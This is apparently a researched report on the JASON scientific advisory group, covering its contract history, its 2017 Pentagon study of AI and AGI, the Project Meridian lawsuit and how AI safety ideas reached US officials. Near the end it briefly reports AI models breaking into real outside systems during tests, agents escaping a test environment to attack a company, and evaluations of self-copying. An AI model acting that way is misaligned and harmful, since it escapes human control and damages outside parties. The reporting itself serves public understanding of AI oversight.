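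This does not explain why the Pentagon closed the contract to those agencies instead of charging them a larger share. Nor did anyone explain why an office that was soliciting bids for a five-year program in November needed only one study by March. The saving of about $7 million a year was also small compared with the request for research and engineering, which had grown by $9 billion to $104 billion. But the office had offered to buy one more study, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to punish the group for its conclusions.

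Some people doubted that JASON was worth saving. Jill Aitoro, the editor of Defense News (2019), argued that the idea had been novel in the 1960s but that the Pentagon now had RAND, the national academies, DARPA and the laboratories of companies such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing. She conceded that some of these had commercial interests, but thought that together they could supply comparable brainpower. But JASON offered more than expertise. A company that builds a weapon can know more about it than any professor, but its commercial interest can make it the wrong choice to judge whether the Pentagon should buy it.

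Aitoro's more serious point was that the Pentagon often ignored its advisers, whoever they were. A former intelligence official made a similar complaint to her paper's reporter, saying that in more than a decade of work they had come across one JASON study, and its findings "didn't really represent reality." Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, wanted to know who had ordered the studies and whether policymakers could use them. JASON could not easily answer because it did not formally track what became of its work.

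### Congress brings JASON back to the Pentagon

In December 2019 Congress tried to keep JASON from losing its sponsor again. *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), a section of the annual defense act, directed the defense secretary to seek an arrangement with JASON within 120 days and moved responsibility from Griffin's office to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. It also required agencies that ordered studies to pay their full cost, including a proportional share of overhead, which addressed much of the Pentagon's complaint about cost.

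The act also listed "methods to defeat existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security" among the subjects on which JASON should advise. Congress thus put the most extreme technology risks into JASON's legal mandate, but a sponsor still had to order and pay for any study of them.

The secretary could not terminate the arrangement until 180 days after notifying the defense committees and giving them a report. The report had to cover four years of JASON's projects, their cost to the department, the effect of ending the arrangement, and where else the government could get comparable advice and at what price. The Pentagon had left roughly the same questions unanswered in the spring.

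The act required the secretary only to "seek to enter into an arrangement." Thomas overstated this when he wrote that the department had to maintain a contract. Fifteen months later, on March 31, 2021, the Pentagon awarded MITRE a contract worth up to $47 million, now under the acquisition office, according to the announcement reproduced by Defense Daily. MITRE was the only bidder, as it had been for NNSA's contract in 2019.

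### JASON's contract in 2026

By March 2026, 98 percent of that contract's ceiling had been spent or committed, according to HigherGov. The Pentagon had extended the period for placing orders from March 31 to August 27. On May 21 it published a notice asking which organizations might want to manage JASON next, with replies due by June 4.

HigherGov reports that the Pentagon planned to consider only federally funded and university-affiliated research centers to manage JASON, because it needed "unbiased research." That excludes ordinary defense companies, which might profit from the systems JASON assesses. The manager must also handle security clearances and follow conflict-of-interest rules, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). MITRE is one of the few organizations that meet these conditions.

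The period for placing new orders under MITRE's contract closed on August 27, but MITRE is to manage JASON from March 1, 2026, to February 28, 2027, under an order that HigherGov (2026) lists at up to $7 million. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since extended the ordering period or chosen a new manager. If it has done neither, MITRE can keep JASON's offices and meetings going through the winter, but agencies have had no obvious way to order new studies through the contract since August.

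The protection Congress wrote in 2019 may not help in that case, because it applies when the secretary terminates the arrangement. In 2019 the Pentagon argued that letting a contract expire was not termination. By that reasoning, the department could let JASON's contract lapse again without giving Congress 180 days' notice. JASON's supporters could reply that the act calls for its advice "on an ongoing basis."

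## JASON's study of artificial intelligence, 2016–2017

JASON gave the Pentagon's research office a report titled *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* in 2017, two years before the office stopped funding the group. Officials had asked how close scientists were to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. They had also asked whether anyone could trust such machines, citing a public letter that a nonprofit concerned with human survival had organized in 2015. JASON's members wrote that claims of an existential threat from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. They also warned that engineers had no good way to verify the AI systems the Pentagon wanted to use. That warning has held up much better than the dismissal of the threat, which made the headlines.

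### An open letter reaches the Pentagon

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico from January 2 to 4, 2015. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, the institute's volunteers worked "to mitigate existential risks to humanity." After the conference, the institute issued an open letter. Elon Musk, who had attended the conference and signed the letter, announced on January 15 that he would donate $10 million for the research the letter called for.

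More than 70 scientists had signed the open letter by January 11, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a University of Cambridge center that studies threats to human survival. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the standard AI textbook, the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that machines smarter than people could be extremely dangerous, also signed.

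Such a mixed group could agree on the text because it was mild. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* predicted huge benefits from AI, asked for research on avoiding "potential pitfalls," and did not mention extinction. Its central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

An attached document, also published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), explained what that would take. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Validity means ensuring that a system doesn't do unwanted things while meeting its formal requirements. Security means preventing unauthorized people from manipulating it, and control means that people can still correct it after it starts operating.

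The fourth question in the Pentagon's 2016 charge to JASON uses the same vocabulary. Officials cited concerns that many leading researchers had raised in the "Open Letter on Artificial Intelligence" and asked whether people could trust AI agents to perform correctly. They wanted to know whether engineers could "verify and validate" the agents and build in enough "security and control" to ensure that they "do what we want them to do."

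The officials named their source and borrowed its phrases, which is unusually good evidence of how a technology risk idea entered an advisory group's work. Nobody had to lobby them privately, as Gordon MacDonald had lobbied Washington about carbon dioxide, because the letter and its famous signers had been in the news. The most likely author of the question is David Han, who organized the study and oversaw basic research on machine intelligence and robotics in the sponsoring office.

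### The four questions

The rest of the charge was more about building AGI than about its dangers. The sponsor was Stephen Welby, the assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering. His office wanted agents that could cope with unfamiliar and hostile surroundings, and noted that robots such as self-driving cars and vacuum cleaners worked well only in narrow, orderly ones. The officials wrote that the Pentagon needed to develop the "science base" for AGI to do better. They described general intelligence as acquiring knowledge, representing it, reasoning and communicating with other agents.

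The first question for JASON was whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed to build a general system that acquires knowledge and organizes it for use. JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no." AI had made enormous progress, but only within individual subjects.

The second question was whether researchers could now create elements of general intelligence for reasoning, planning and solving problems in large, uncertain settings. JASON replied that the new methods worked in some partly known settings, most notably city driving, but that this success did not come from elements of general intelligence.

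The third concerned people. JASON answered that scientists did not understand human social thinking well enough to design systems that users would trust. It saw considerable potential for enabling a system to represent its users' goals, plans and perspective, but referred the sponsor to its warnings about reliability.

In reply to the question taken from the Open Letter, JASON wrote that verification and validation of AI agents were immature. It saw an opportunity for the Pentagon to help turn AI into a true engineering discipline.

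JASON's sponsor asked four questions, all about what scientists could do in 2016. It did not ask how soon AGI might arrive or what might happen if it did, so JASON's remark about existential threats went beyond the sponsor's questions.

### Who briefed JASON

Han arranged talks on June 27, June 28 and July 6, 2016, with several days of discussion. He and Welby opened the first day, followed by John Launchbury of DARPA; Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, president of the main AI research association; Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State; Peter Norvig of Google; and Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern. On the second day JASON heard from Nicholas Roy of MIT, John Laird of the University of Michigan and four government scientists: Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation, Brian Sadler of the Army's research laboratory, Marc Steinberg of the Navy's research office and Steven Rogers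 of the Air Force's laboratory. The July speakers were Honglak Lee of Michigan, Jitendra Malik and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon.

Russell, Dietterich and Norvig had all signed the Open Letter. Russell's talk to JASON was called "Prospects for General Intelligence," so the group had at least one chance to hear the case for concern from the letter's first-listed signer, though his remarks are not public. JASON's members later praised software by Russell and his colleagues that distinguishes possible secret nuclear tests from earthquakes. But when they described the letter, they named only Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking as signers, and did not mention that three of the computer scientists who had just briefed them had also signed.

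JASON's members had security clearances, but the group reported that all the briefings for this study were unclassified, that most came from academics, and that none described a weapon or system the Pentagon was developing. The study covered only basic research, so JASON could assess the science behind military AI but not whether any particular program was safe.

Norvig was the only speaker from a company. No one came from DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol that March, or from OpenAI, which was then six months old.

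### Why engineers could not check a neural network

Most of the report explains deep learning, the method behind AI's recent success. A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds them up with a constant, and usually replaces a negative result with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Engineers do not choose the weights. A computer runs examples through the network, measures the error E in the answers, and changes each weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

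new w = w − η × (∂E/∂w)

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the step size. After enough repetitions, the network may perform very well, using millions or billions of weights that no person selected.

An engineer can usually trace a mistake in an ordinary program to a line of code, but a neural network's behavior depends on all its weights together. The weights depend on the training examples and their order, so two networks trained for the same job will probably disagree in rare cases. JASON concluded that nobody could know how a network would respond to every possible input.

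Testing could not settle the matter either, because there are too many possible inputs to try. A color picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high consists of three million numbers, so it corresponds to a point in a space of three million dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like random noise. Pictures of animals occupy thin, tangled slices of it, and testers can sample only a few places along the boundaries the network has to draw between them.

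JASON illustrated the danger with an experiment that Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues had published in 2015. Their network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. The researchers calculated which change to the pixels would push the network toward a different answer, and added a faint version of it to the photograph. People still saw a panda, but the network now classified the image as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. JASON's members argued, from intuition rather than proof, that a space so large will always contain such pockets of error. They wrote that a commercial service might be able to tolerate a few absurd mistakes, but a military system probably could not.

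JASON's members used the term "ilities" for qualities that AI lacked, such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. To judge how far AI had to go, they used a scheme that the computer scientist Mary Shaw had described in 1990. In it, a field begins as a craft, becomes a commercial business that works by trial and error, and turns into professional engineering only when it has a science to rely on. They thought deep learning was early in the commercial stage and that the nature of neural networks might make the last step unusually hard. Willis Ware's task force had said something similar about operating systems in 1970.

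JASON suggested making the neural network one part of a larger system, supervised by other parts that engineers could check by ordinary methods. It also advised the Pentagon to specify acceptable error rates, to test systems outside the conditions they were expected to encounter, and to change its purchasing rules, since most AI models need periodic retraining.

JASON's members did not always apply this caution themselves. They wrote in their summary that policy was now holding back self-driving vehicles more than technology was. But in a later chapter they wrote that these cars were only beginning to perform acceptably in easy conditions, and that military versions would take at least a decade of hard work.

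### What JASON dismissed and what it recommended

JASON's members cited no survey for their statement about what most computer scientists believed. They relied mainly on the AI100 panel, a group of prominent AI researchers who had looked ahead to 2030. The panel found no reason to regard AI as "an imminent threat to humankind" and thought that machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. Both conclusions were about the near term, so a person who feared what AGI might do in 2045 could have agreed with them.

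JASON also misdescribed the Open Letter, writing that the signers had "cautioned against dire consequences." As examples, it quoted Hawking's remark to the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" and Musk's description of AI as humanity's biggest existential threat, neither of which is in the letter. JASON therefore rejected a claim the letter did not make, while agreeing with its request for research on trustworthy systems.

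JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its funding of AGI research "modest" because the field was not advancing quickly and the armed forces did not need it. The department's plans for staying ahead of China and Russia relied on capabilities such as faster-than-human reactions, teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and software that helps people make decisions, none of which depended on AGI. JASON thought that using AI to assist people was much more promising. It also urged the Pentagon to support a discipline of AI engineering, especially work on the "ilities," qualities such as reliability and maintainability.

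### "AI won't threaten humanity"

Steven Aftergood was the first to write about the report. The sponsor had cleared it for public release, so this time he did not have to fight for a copy. In his account for the Federation of American Scientists, he emphasized verification, which he called "a major obstacle" to the Pentagon's use of AI. He also wrote that a robot revolt might remain fiction forever, a stronger claim than JASON had made.

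Other reporters led with the reassurance. Motherboard's headline was *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, and IT Pro's was *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. JASON had not ruled anything out, but "at best uninformed" is a memorable phrase, and few readers were likely to go on to a chapter on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, told Motherboard that he agreed existential threats were unlikely in the near term. He was more worried about an arms race in autonomous weapons. JASON and the letter's organizers were therefore closer on timing than the headlines implied. Andrew Owen Martin, a British AI specialist, went further than either and said AGI was "not even possible."

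A Pentagon spokesperson told the same publication that the department reads and carefully considers all of JASON's reports when deciding what research to fund. The statement confirms that the department received the AI report, but it could apply to any JASON report.

### From JASON to the 2020 AI principles

Two of the Pentagon's later actions resemble JASON's advice, but no known document traces either to the 2017 report. The Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, which RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* describes as a milestone, and DARPA began to fund defenses against tricks like the altered panda. Many people were recommending more military AI by then, and the panda experiment was well known to researchers before JASON described it. Concerns about the "ilities" did not delay the use of AI in war. American forces were already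 using it in Iraq and Syria by November 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019).

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI can be clearly traced to a different group, the Defense Innovation Board, which the department asked to propose some in July 2018. Unlike JASON, the board was a chartered committee and had to work partly in public. It planned a public session alongside each of its three expert meetings, but had to cancel the Harvard one in January 2019 because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the legally required notices.

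The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the long document supporting the October 2019 proposal, sets out five principles. People should remain responsible for what AI systems do. The Defense Department should avoid unintended bias that harms people. Its technical staff should understand how the systems work and be able to trace their data and design. Each system should have a defined use, and the department should test its safety and reliability for that use throughout its life. It should be possible to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

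The board could only recommend principles. Michael McQuade, a board member, said that adopting any of them was up to the secretary of defense, according to C4ISRNET's *Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles* (2019). The Pentagon adopted all five in 2020. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* found the two lists nearly identical, though the board wrote that "human beings should" exercise judgment and the department wrote that its personnel "will." Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that the board's recommendations had "led to the adoption" of the principles, in a statement carried by American Security Today's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*.

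JASON's role is harder to establish. The board advised the Pentagon's research office to "cultivate and grow the field of AI engineering," which is very close to what JASON had told the same office. The board interviewed Welby, who had sponsored JASON's study, and consulted Hebert, who had briefed JASON. It also cited a 2016 presentation by Launchbury with the same title as his JASON briefing. But the board did not mention JASON in its principles and recommendations or in their footnotes. It could have taken the idea of AI engineering from someone else, such as the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, whom it also consulted.

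The influence of AI safety researchers on the Defense Innovation Board is easier to document. The board interviewed a representative of the Future of Life Institute and consulted Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, and it cited a 2016 paper on AI safety problems that he had co-written. To support its principle about shutting systems down, it cited a paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, both signatories of the Open Letter, on how to interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to resist interruption. The board also said in a footnote that "concerns over AI systems learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable." Less than three years earlier, JASON had told the same department that fears of this kind came from people who did not understand the field.

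### JASON's judgment of AGI, ten years later

By December 2026 a single AI model can write software, explain a legal document, discuss a photograph and operate a computer. AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. JASON's answer to the first question, that AI advances one domain at a time, no longer describes the technology, though people still argue about whether these abilities amount to AGI.

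JASON's members were probably right about the state of AI in 2016, but they were wrong to predict that deep learning "may impact AGI only modestly," because today's general models are deep neural networks. JASON had already described the main ingredients of those models. It explained how a network can learn language by reading a sentence one word at a time and predicting the next. Elsewhere it noted that networks became more accurate as they grew and saw more examples, and that computing power was the main limit on both. Companies later built general models by training networks of a newer design to predict text, with vastly more data and computing. JASON also gave an example of a question that no machine could then discuss, whether a passerby in a photograph would tip an accordion player, and added that a large enough record of human activity might make it possible.

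JASON's doubts about verification have held up better. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, Anthropic described how its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that they were not. They were far more capable than anything JASON had studied, but engineers still could not be sure the models would do what people wanted.

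JASON's error about timing mostly reflected expert opinion. The AI100 panel did not expect anything like AGI soon, and Tegmark, who worried about AGI more than most, agreed about the near term. In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created, still saw a fundamental difference between AI's narrow skills and human abilities, according to NSCAI's *AI in Context*. Different speakers in 2016 would probably have given JASON a similar forecast.

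The charge contributed to the error by describing general intelligence in the terms of an older tradition in AI, with an emphasis on knowledge representation and reasoning. JASON therefore treated AGI as a small branch of research in that area, and judged AGI's prospects by how many scientists worked in the branch and how fast it was moving. These facts about one group of researchers could not show how close machines were to reaching general ability by some other route.

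The choice of speakers reinforced this. Forbus and Laird, who spoke about human-level and general AI, worked on software modeled on how the mind is organized. JASON listed such systems among the areas it did not expect to advance rapidly soon. Only the title of Lee's talk connected deep learning with general intelligence. Han had invited a reasonable range of people for the question as his office understood it, but his office treated AGI as separate from the technology that would bring it closer.

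None of this required JASON to call the warnings uninformed. The charge had treated the Open Letter respectfully, and three of the letter's signers had come to speak. When JASON studied climate change in the 1970s, its members built their own model and compared the result with the specialists' forecasts. For the AI study, JASON had no such model of when AGI would arrive, so it reported what it took to be the majority view among computer scientists, with more confidence than the evidence could support. It could have said that AGI did not look close, that nobody could say how far away it was, and that deep learning might be one way to reach it. All of that was consistent with what JASON wrote elsewhere in the report.

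It is unknown whether the mistake did any harm. The Pentagon has not said whether JASON's advice led it to spend less on AGI or on making it safe.

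## Project Meridian, 2026

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies the United States will need in future wars. He chose three people to lead it: Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla; Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons company Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. MITRE, the nonprofit that manages JASON, will write the report. On November 2, three watchdog groups sued, alleging that the project is an illegal federal advisory committee. The Pentagon says MITRE is responsible for the work, so the case may depend on whether MITRE or the Pentagon created the panel.

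### What Hegseth asked for

Hegseth announced the study to junior officers and non-commissioned officers at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. He told them it was "not about developing new strategies or new policies" but about capabilities. In the memo commissioning the project, he asked the panel to study future battlefields, identify the weapons and technologies troops would need to dominate them, and propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding those weapons. *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the memo named artificial intelligence, autonomy, directed energy (such as laser weapons), robotics and biotechnology as the fields that would change how wars are fought. In the memo, Hegseth also told the Joint Staff and the armed services to be ready to connect their own research to the project.

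The findings are due on January 28, 2027. The Pentagon promised to publish an unclassified report, with a separate classified annex, according to IANS's *Elon Musk to co-lead Pentagon study on future of warfare* (2026). Few JASON sponsors commit to publication so early.

The department already had an official committee that could have taken on such a study. Eight months earlier, Hegseth had approved the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which must follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). It is unclear why he did not use it.

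Project Meridian was one of six initiatives in the speech. Another was a plan to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 to expand the use of autonomous systems across the armed forces. If the panel recommends more autonomous weapons, it will be hard to argue that its advice changed policy, because Hegseth had already chosen that direction on the day he created the panel.

### The leaders and their companies

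Demarest (2026) noted in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* that this was Musk's first official advisory role since his public falling-out with President Trump in 2025. Musk's company SpaceX launches many of the government's national security satellites. Luckey's company, Anduril, sells the Pentagon jammers, interceptors, rocket motors and uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters. Experts from universities, policy organizations and industry are to support the three leaders.

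Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, oversees the project. In December 2025 he told reporters he would like to see "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs" flourish. Two of the project's leaders are from companies he named.

There is a reasonable case for asking such people for advice. They have built weapons and rockets that the armed forces now depend on, and they know better than most professors what a company can make in a few years. Even Waldman (2026), a hostile columnist, agreed in *"Project Meridian" is the stuff of satire* that drones would matter in future wars and that huge, decades-long programs like the F-35 fighter cause problems. He objected that Luckey stands to make money from the direction he wants American defense to take.

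In May the Pentagon had taken a stricter approach to a much smaller role, planning to bar ordinary defense companies from managing JASON. The manager would only have administered the program, whereas Musk and Luckey are directing a study.

The panel first met on the day Hegseth announced it. By November 2 it had met at least twice, according to the lawsuit.

### What MITRE is responsible for

Hegseth's memo said that Michael would commission the project through an unnamed partner organization. On October 2, MITRE announced that the Pentagon had commissioned it to lead the effort, and named Gingrich, Musk and Luckey as co-directors. The Dispute Index's case summary, *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), reports that the department said a research center operated by MITRE would manage the study and write the final report.

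The Pentagon gave its main answer on conflicts of interest before anyone sued. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) reports that National Public Radio asked about the leaders' companies, which could benefit from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons. A spokesperson replied that MITRE was responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applied conflict-of-interest safeguards. Anduril and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, did not respond to NPR's questions on the subject.

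The public accounts of that answer do not describe the safeguards. The usual safeguard is recusal, in which a member stays out of any discussion that affects his own company. That would be hard to apply here because the study covers everything from underground warfare to the space between the Earth and the Moon, and Musk and Luckey would have to recuse themselves from much of it. MITRE's staff could instead write the conclusions themselves and overrule the co-directors when necessary, but MITRE would then have to stand up to people whom the defense secretary had personally presented as the study's leaders. MITRE depends heavily on federal contracts, and in 2019 it stopped supporting JASON when the Pentagon told it to.

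The department also did not tell NPR whether Musk and Luckey were working as special government employees, meaning temporary officials, or as contractors. A criminal law generally bars officials, including temporary ones, from working on government matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver. It usually does not cover a contractor's consultants, who follow the contractor's rules instead. If the two men are employees, the law applies to them and the Pentagon will find it harder to say that the panel belongs to MITRE. That claim is easier to make if they are contractors, but the public then has to rely on MITRE's private rules to prevent conflicts of interest.

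### The lawsuit

The three groups are Public Citizen, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW). They sued the department, Hegseth and Michael in federal court in Washington. In their *Complaint* (2026), they allege that Project Meridian is a federal advisory committee and that the department has ignored the requirements that come with that status. They say the project has no charter, meets in private, and does not make its records public.

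Their third claim is that the panel lacks the balance of viewpoints that FACA requires. They allege that Musk and Luckey have substantial financial interests in the recommendations, and that other members either have direct financial stakes or are "dedicated to aggressive military action." The groups put the number of other members with substantial interests at more than a dozen in CREW's *New lawsuit challenges Hegseth's illegal "Future of Warfare" committee* (2026).

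FACA does not forbid members with financial interests. Official committees often include people from the industries they advise on, and under the law, members with other views should balance them. The groups allege that no members hold other views, so a membership list showing this would be their best evidence.

For a court to hear the case, the plaintiffs must also show that the Pentagon's conduct harms them. CREW regularly uses records that FACA makes available. Public Citizen campaigns against AI weapons, arguing that they could start an arms race, kill civilians and work less well than their makers promise. According to the complaint, the announced members do not represent the point of view of an organization with this kind of expertise. POGO employs William Hartung, who has written three books on defense contracting.

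The plaintiffs want the court to cancel Hegseth's memo and stop the panel's work until the Pentagon complies with FACA. They also want the court to bar the department from accepting or acting on any recommendations the panel makes while it is violating FACA.

Some public statements by critics of Project Meridian go further than their evidence. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, said that the project would "outsource design of grand military strategy" to Musk and Luckey, although Hegseth had said it would not develop strategy. Weissman also predicted that the two men would recommend much more spending on AI weapons. They may well do so, but the panel has not reported yet.

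### When an agency "establishes" or "utilizes" a committee

In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a literal reading of the word "utilizes" in FACA, which would have covered almost any group an official consults. One of the groups now suing over Meridian lost that case.

For decades, the Justice Department had asked a committee of the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organization, to rate potential nominees for federal judgeships. Public Citizen argued that the department "utilized" the committee. The Court noted that on this reading a president could not consult his own political party about appointments without following FACA, and it did not believe Congress had intended that. It interpreted "utilized" to cover groups the government sets up indirectly, such as through a quasi-public body like the National Academy of Sciences. The bar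 association had created its committee itself, and the government neither funded nor ran it.

The next year the federal appeals court in Washington applied this reasoning to contractors in *Food Chemical News v. Young*. The Food and Drug Administration had hired a private federation of scientific societies to study food safety, and a trade publication wanted to attend the meetings of the federation's expert panel. The court ruled that an agency "establishes" a panel only if it actually forms it, and "utilizes" a panel only if agency officials can strictly manage it. The federation had formed and run this panel, so the publication had no right to attend.

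In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), the same court extended the rule. The Environmental Protection Agency had hired a contractor to convene experts to review its work on benzene, a toxic chemical. Although the agency had decided it needed the panel and had suggested members, the court held that the contractor had established the panel because the contractor made the final selection.

In *VoteVets Action Fund v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2021), a veterans' group sued over three private citizens, acquaintances of President Trump from his Mar-a-Lago club in Florida, who allegedly advised the department regularly on its policies. They had no charter or official titles. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it because the group had plausibly alleged that the three men formed an advisory committee covered by FACA. The court did not decide whether they actually had. Under the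 ruling, a plaintiff with a detailed and believable account can usually survive an early motion to dismiss, and may then be able to obtain internal documents.

The court that decided the last three cases would hear any appeal over Meridian, so the trial judge has to follow them.

### How each side can use the contractor

The Pentagon's best precedent is *Byrd*, under which an agency can think of a study, write the question and suggest who should answer it without establishing a committee, as long as the contractor makes the final choice. Government lawyers can argue that MITRE manages the project and writes the report, and that Musk, Luckey and Gingrich are advising MITRE. They can also point out that the department has bought JASON's advice through MITRE for years without giving JASON a charter.

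Scott Amey of POGO rejected this argument two days after the groups sued. In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), he accused the Pentagon of presenting the committee as "some kind of contractor-like service" and said that Hegseth's memo did not describe the committee's work that way. He was only partly right, because the memo said that Michael would use a partner organization.

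The order of events is better evidence for the plaintiffs. On September 30, Hegseth commissioned the project, the Pentagon announced its leaders, and the panel met. MITRE announced its role two days later. Contractors formed the panel in *Food Chemical News* and chose the members in *Byrd*, but MITRE seems to have had little say over three leaders whom the defense secretary had already introduced to an audience of troops.

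The comparison with JASON also helps the plaintiffs. JASON existed before MITRE managed it, and it gave up its DARPA contract to keep choosing its own members. The Pentagon has chosen Project Meridian's members and decided who is in charge.

The department could still win on facts that are not public. If MITRE signed a contract during the summer, proposed the co-directors itself and chose the supporting experts, the September announcement would look more like publicity for a contractor's study. Emails showing that Michael's staff picked the members and set the agendas would weaken the department's case. They would also support the claim that the Pentagon "utilizes" the panel, which depends on who controls it day to day. A deadline and a written question prove little about control, since contractors routinely get both.

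The plaintiffs could also argue that MITRE is not really private. In 1997 the appeals court held that FACA covered a National Academy of Sciences committee because the academy was quasi-public. Congress quickly exempted the academy and gave it its own lighter rules, but did not exempt organizations like MITRE. Since MITRE exists largely to run federally funded research centers, a judge might find it more like the academy than like a federation of scientific societies. That ruling could affect many other studies, possibly including JASON's, so a judge would probably prefer to decide the case on who formed this panel.

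On the facts known so far, the plaintiffs' argument that the Pentagon established Project Meridian is stronger than the argument that it did not. Their claims about the charter and the closed meetings are also simpler than their claim about balance. It is easy to check whether a charter exists, but judges disagree about whether courts can decide if a committee is balanced. In a 1989 case over a food safety committee, one of the three appeals judges thought courts had no standard for judging balance.

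### Whether a ruling can come in time

The government normally has 60 days after being served to answer a lawsuit, so the Pentagon's answer may not be due until January. The Dispute Index had found no public response from the department by November 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has responded in court since then or whether the judge has ruled on anything. Unless the plaintiffs win an emergency order, the panel could deliver its report before the court decides whether the panel is legal.

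The next most important request would be the ban on using the recommendations. Courts grant such bans reluctantly. In 1998 the federal appeals court in Washington called them a remedy of last resort. That case concerned an academy committee that had reviewed the Energy Department's laser fusion program, part of the effort to maintain nuclear weapons without testing them. In 2020 a judge found that a presidential commission on policing had violated FACA, but he eventually let it release its report with a disclaimer about the violation.

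Even a complete victory would not open all the meetings, because official committees can close sessions that involve classified information, as the Pentagon's board did for three days in Huntsville. But the department would have to publish a charter, release the records it could not lawfully withhold, and defend its choice of members.

### AI risk on the panel

In his memo, Hegseth names AI as a field that will change warfare and asks which technologies would give the United States superiority. The memo's statement of the panel's task does not mention safety, and it refers to testing only as a step between developing a weapon and fielding it. In 2016, the Pentagon's research office, which Michael now heads, asked JASON whether people could trust AI agents to do what they wanted.

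The Pentagon's announcement did not assign any of the three leaders to examine the risks of AI. The plaintiffs allege that the panel as a whole has "no countervailing voices" to weigh the public dangers of relying on AI in war, but one of the supporting experts may work on the subject.

Musk is the panel member best known for warning about AI. He signed the 2015 open letter that the Pentagon later quoted to JASON, and paid for research on the problems it raised. But he now owns an AI business and leads a company with large Pentagon contracts. His past warnings do not show what he will recommend, because someone who fears a technology may still conclude that his own country must master it first.

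Gingrich also warned for years that an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area, could devastate the United States. According to Waldman, he argued that the threat required preemptive strikes on North Korea and Iran. If the panel does discuss the dangers of AI, it may similarly treat them as a reason to build more weapons before an enemy does.

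## How AI safety ideas reached US national security officials, 2023–2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By October, President Trump had set up a task force to deal with the dangers of AI. Its vice chair is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who oversees Project Meridian. Nothing public suggests that a JASON study or a closed forum prompted Trump to act.

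AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through error, misuse or loss of human control. Between 2023 and 2026, its ideas reached defense and intelligence officials through think tanks, strategy papers, fellowships, companies and public incidents. Informal advisory groups played a small part. Officials acted most readily on ideas that resembled threats they already handled, such as stolen secrets, biological weapons and competition with China.

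### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required a separate memorandum for the national security agencies, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft the order, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. RAND confirmed that its staff had helped and said that getting research to policymakers was its job.

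Biden signed the memorandum on October 24, 2024. Its main idea from safety research was the dangerous-capability test, in which evaluators check, before a company releases a model, whether it can do particular harmful things. In early 2023, ARC Evals, a small nonprofit group, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather resources. That May, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues at several laboratories and universities proposed making such tests routine.

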